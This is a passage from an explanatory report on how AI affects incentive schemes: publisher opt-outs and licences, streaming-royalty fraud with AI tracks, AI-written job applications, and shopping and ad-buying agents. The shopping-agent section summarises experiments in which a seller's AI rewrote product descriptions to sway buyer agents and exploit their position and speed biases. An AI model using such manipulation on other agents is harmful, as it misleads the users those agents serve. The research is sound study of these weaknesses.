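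Google now lets publishers exclude their content from its AI answers, an option it expanded under pressure from UK regulators. Microsoft's Bing has announced that it will apply separate settings for training AI models and for generating answers from February 1, 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule*). Google, OpenAI and others also plan to support a shared signal that keeps a site's content out of training.

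Opting out does little for a publisher acting alone. If one recipe site withdraws, Google can write the same answer from other recipe sites. The overview still appears above the results and draws clicks away from them, and the site that withdrew also loses its citation. That loss is small, since Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews brought only about 8 percent of all clicks. If most good publishers withdrew together, the engine would lose material it needs, but they would have to coordinate.

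Licences pay publishers directly. Google says about 400 publishers have joined its licensing pilot for news. People Inc., the owner of *People* magazine, lost 26 percent of its core web sessions while its licensing revenue rose 49 percent to $52.7 million (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). Agarwal and Sen warn that such deals may favour large publishers, which have more bargaining power, even though small publishers have lost the largest share of their visits.

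The form of payment also affects publishers' incentives. A fixed fee for access resembles the flat wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, since it gives publishers no reason to game any measure. Payment per citation would make every technique for attracting citations more profitable. If anyone could join the scheme, it would probably attract sites built only to be cited, much as payment per impression attracted sites built only to show ads.

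### Streaming music

Streaming services typically put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it by plays. If a track receives $n$ of the $N$ plays in a month, its owners receive

$$\text{payment} = \text{pool} \times \frac{n}{N}$$

The uploader supplies the track, the service counts the plays, and almost anyone can upload through a distributor. Plays are a proxy for the target, which is music that people want to hear. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that pooling subscribers' fees makes the system especially vulnerable to fake plays. In a hypothetical example, a bot account that costs $12 a month and plays 1,000 tracks a day at 0.3 cents each would claim $90 a month from the pool, nearly all of it other artists' money. If the service instead divided each subscriber's fee among the tracks that subscriber played, the account could never claim more than it paid in.

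Cheap AI tracks make this fraud easier because the operator can spread fake plays over thousands of songs, so no single song looks suspicious. Deezer, a French streaming service, has used a detector for fully AI-generated music since January 2025. The table combines figures from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) and Deezer (2025). The last column is calculated from the other two.

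| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

By June 2026 the number of AI tracks uploaded to Deezer had reached almost 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. Deezer gave the same figure in October, when it introduced a switch for filtering out AI music. The AI tracks seem to have added to other uploads rather than replaced them, since other uploads have stayed roughly level. This holds only if the AI detector works, because any AI track it misses is counted as human-made.

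Listeners hear very little of this music. AI tracks make up 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* gave figures from 2025, when AI tracks were 28 percent of uploads. They accounted for 0.5 percent of streams then, and up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, which also leaves about 0.15 percent. Genuine listening has therefore grown much less than AI tracks' share of streams, and may not have grown at all.

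To limit the damage, Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its automated recommendations and its editors' playlists, so almost nobody finds a new one without looking for it. It also pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent. Unlike the platform in Chaimanowong's model, Deezer can identify most fully AI-generated tracks, so it can act on them directly instead of steering creators with bonuses.

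Uploads keep growing because these measures don't raise the cost of making another track, which is close to zero. Distributors usually send a track to many services at once, so an uploader who earns nothing on Deezer may still earn something elsewhere. A service can keep AI tracks away from its listeners without reducing the supply. Similarly, an advertiser can use an inclusion list to avoid made-for-advertising sites, but those sites still sell ad space to other advertisers.

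The exclusion also makes demand harder to judge. Deezer first removed AI songs from playlists partly to find out how many people would play them unprompted, according to Michigan Public (2025). The low share of streams shows that few people do, but not how much people would listen if Deezer recommended the songs. The evidence of fraud and of the large number of uploads comes only from Deezer's own measurements. There is no comparable evidence that listeners now hear worse music, on Deezer or on services that don't exclude AI tracks.

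### Job applications that anyone can write

An employer can learn something about an applicant from an application letter even if the employer doesn't care about letters. Suppose a letter tailored to the job takes a capable applicant $10 worth of time and a less capable one $30, and the better prospects it brings are worth $20 to either. Only capable applicants write one, so the employer can identify them by their letters. If AI reduces the cost to $1 for everyone, both kinds of applicant write one, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

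*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, to measure how closely each application fitted the job description. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the least capable fifth 14 percent more often. Galdin and Silbert measured how much value the applications lost as a signal, but the damage to hiring comes from simulating an extreme case. In practice, employers can look for other information.

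*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a tool on Freelancer.com that wrote cover letters for workers. Workers with access to the tool submitted letters that better matched the job, and they received more callbacks. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 51 percent, and employers relied more on workers' previous jobs. Job histories are harder to fake than letters, but they favour established workers, so capable newcomers may have lost their best way to stand out.

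Unlike most advertisers, these employers read the applications themselves and see the finished work within days or weeks, so they could notice that the letters had stopped being useful.

### Agents that shop and buy ads

A shopping agent is an AI system that compares products and may buy one on a user's behalf. Sellers write the listings, the agent evaluates them, and the seller it picks gets the sale. The user receives the product but rarely sees the alternatives the agent rejected.

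In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a mock online shop, randomly changing each product's position, price and labels. The agents reacted to prices and ratings in sensible directions, but they also favoured products in the top row, and different models preferred different columns. They avoided products marked as sponsored and preferred endorsed ones. A second AI system, acting for a seller, then made small changes to a product's description. Some of these changes substantially increased the seller's share of purchases, although the product was the same.

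A seller who serves many buyers could run such tests cheaply and repeatedly. The GEO survey describes tests on e-commerce listings in which ten of fifteen common rewriting tips had no effect or made things worse. Systematically optimised rewrites did better, and much the same approach worked across product types. If that held in real shops, sellers would soon copy the approach from one another, and each seller's advantage would shrink.

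Agents may also reward sellers for something other than their listings. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Businesses in a real market with such agents would have a strong incentive to compete on speed. These experiments show that sellers can exploit weaknesses in agents, but not that real sellers have made their products worse. They also used models from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

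Ad-buying agents work in a market whose suppliers have decades of practice. Rijo (2026) reported in *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* that in a survey of 2,020 marketers for DoubleVerify, 50 percent used outside AI tools to optimise bids in 2026, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Marketers still spent almost ten hours a week adjusting campaigns by hand, only 14 minutes less than in 2025. DoubleVerify sells this kind of bidding software, and its report doesn't include the number of people who answered the questions about bidding.

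A more capable bidder with the old goals would probably just find made-for-advertising sites faster. PPC Land's *Ad tech repriced everything this week except the thing doing the counting* (2026) reports that a company that detects invalid traffic found substantially more machine clicks under a new type of search campaign than under the setting it replaces. This may be a sign of trouble, but the company profits from concern about such clicks, and a difference between two settings doesn't show that anyone adapted to the new one. To test for adaptation, researchers would have to follow the same sites or sellers before and after buyers handed their decisions to agents.
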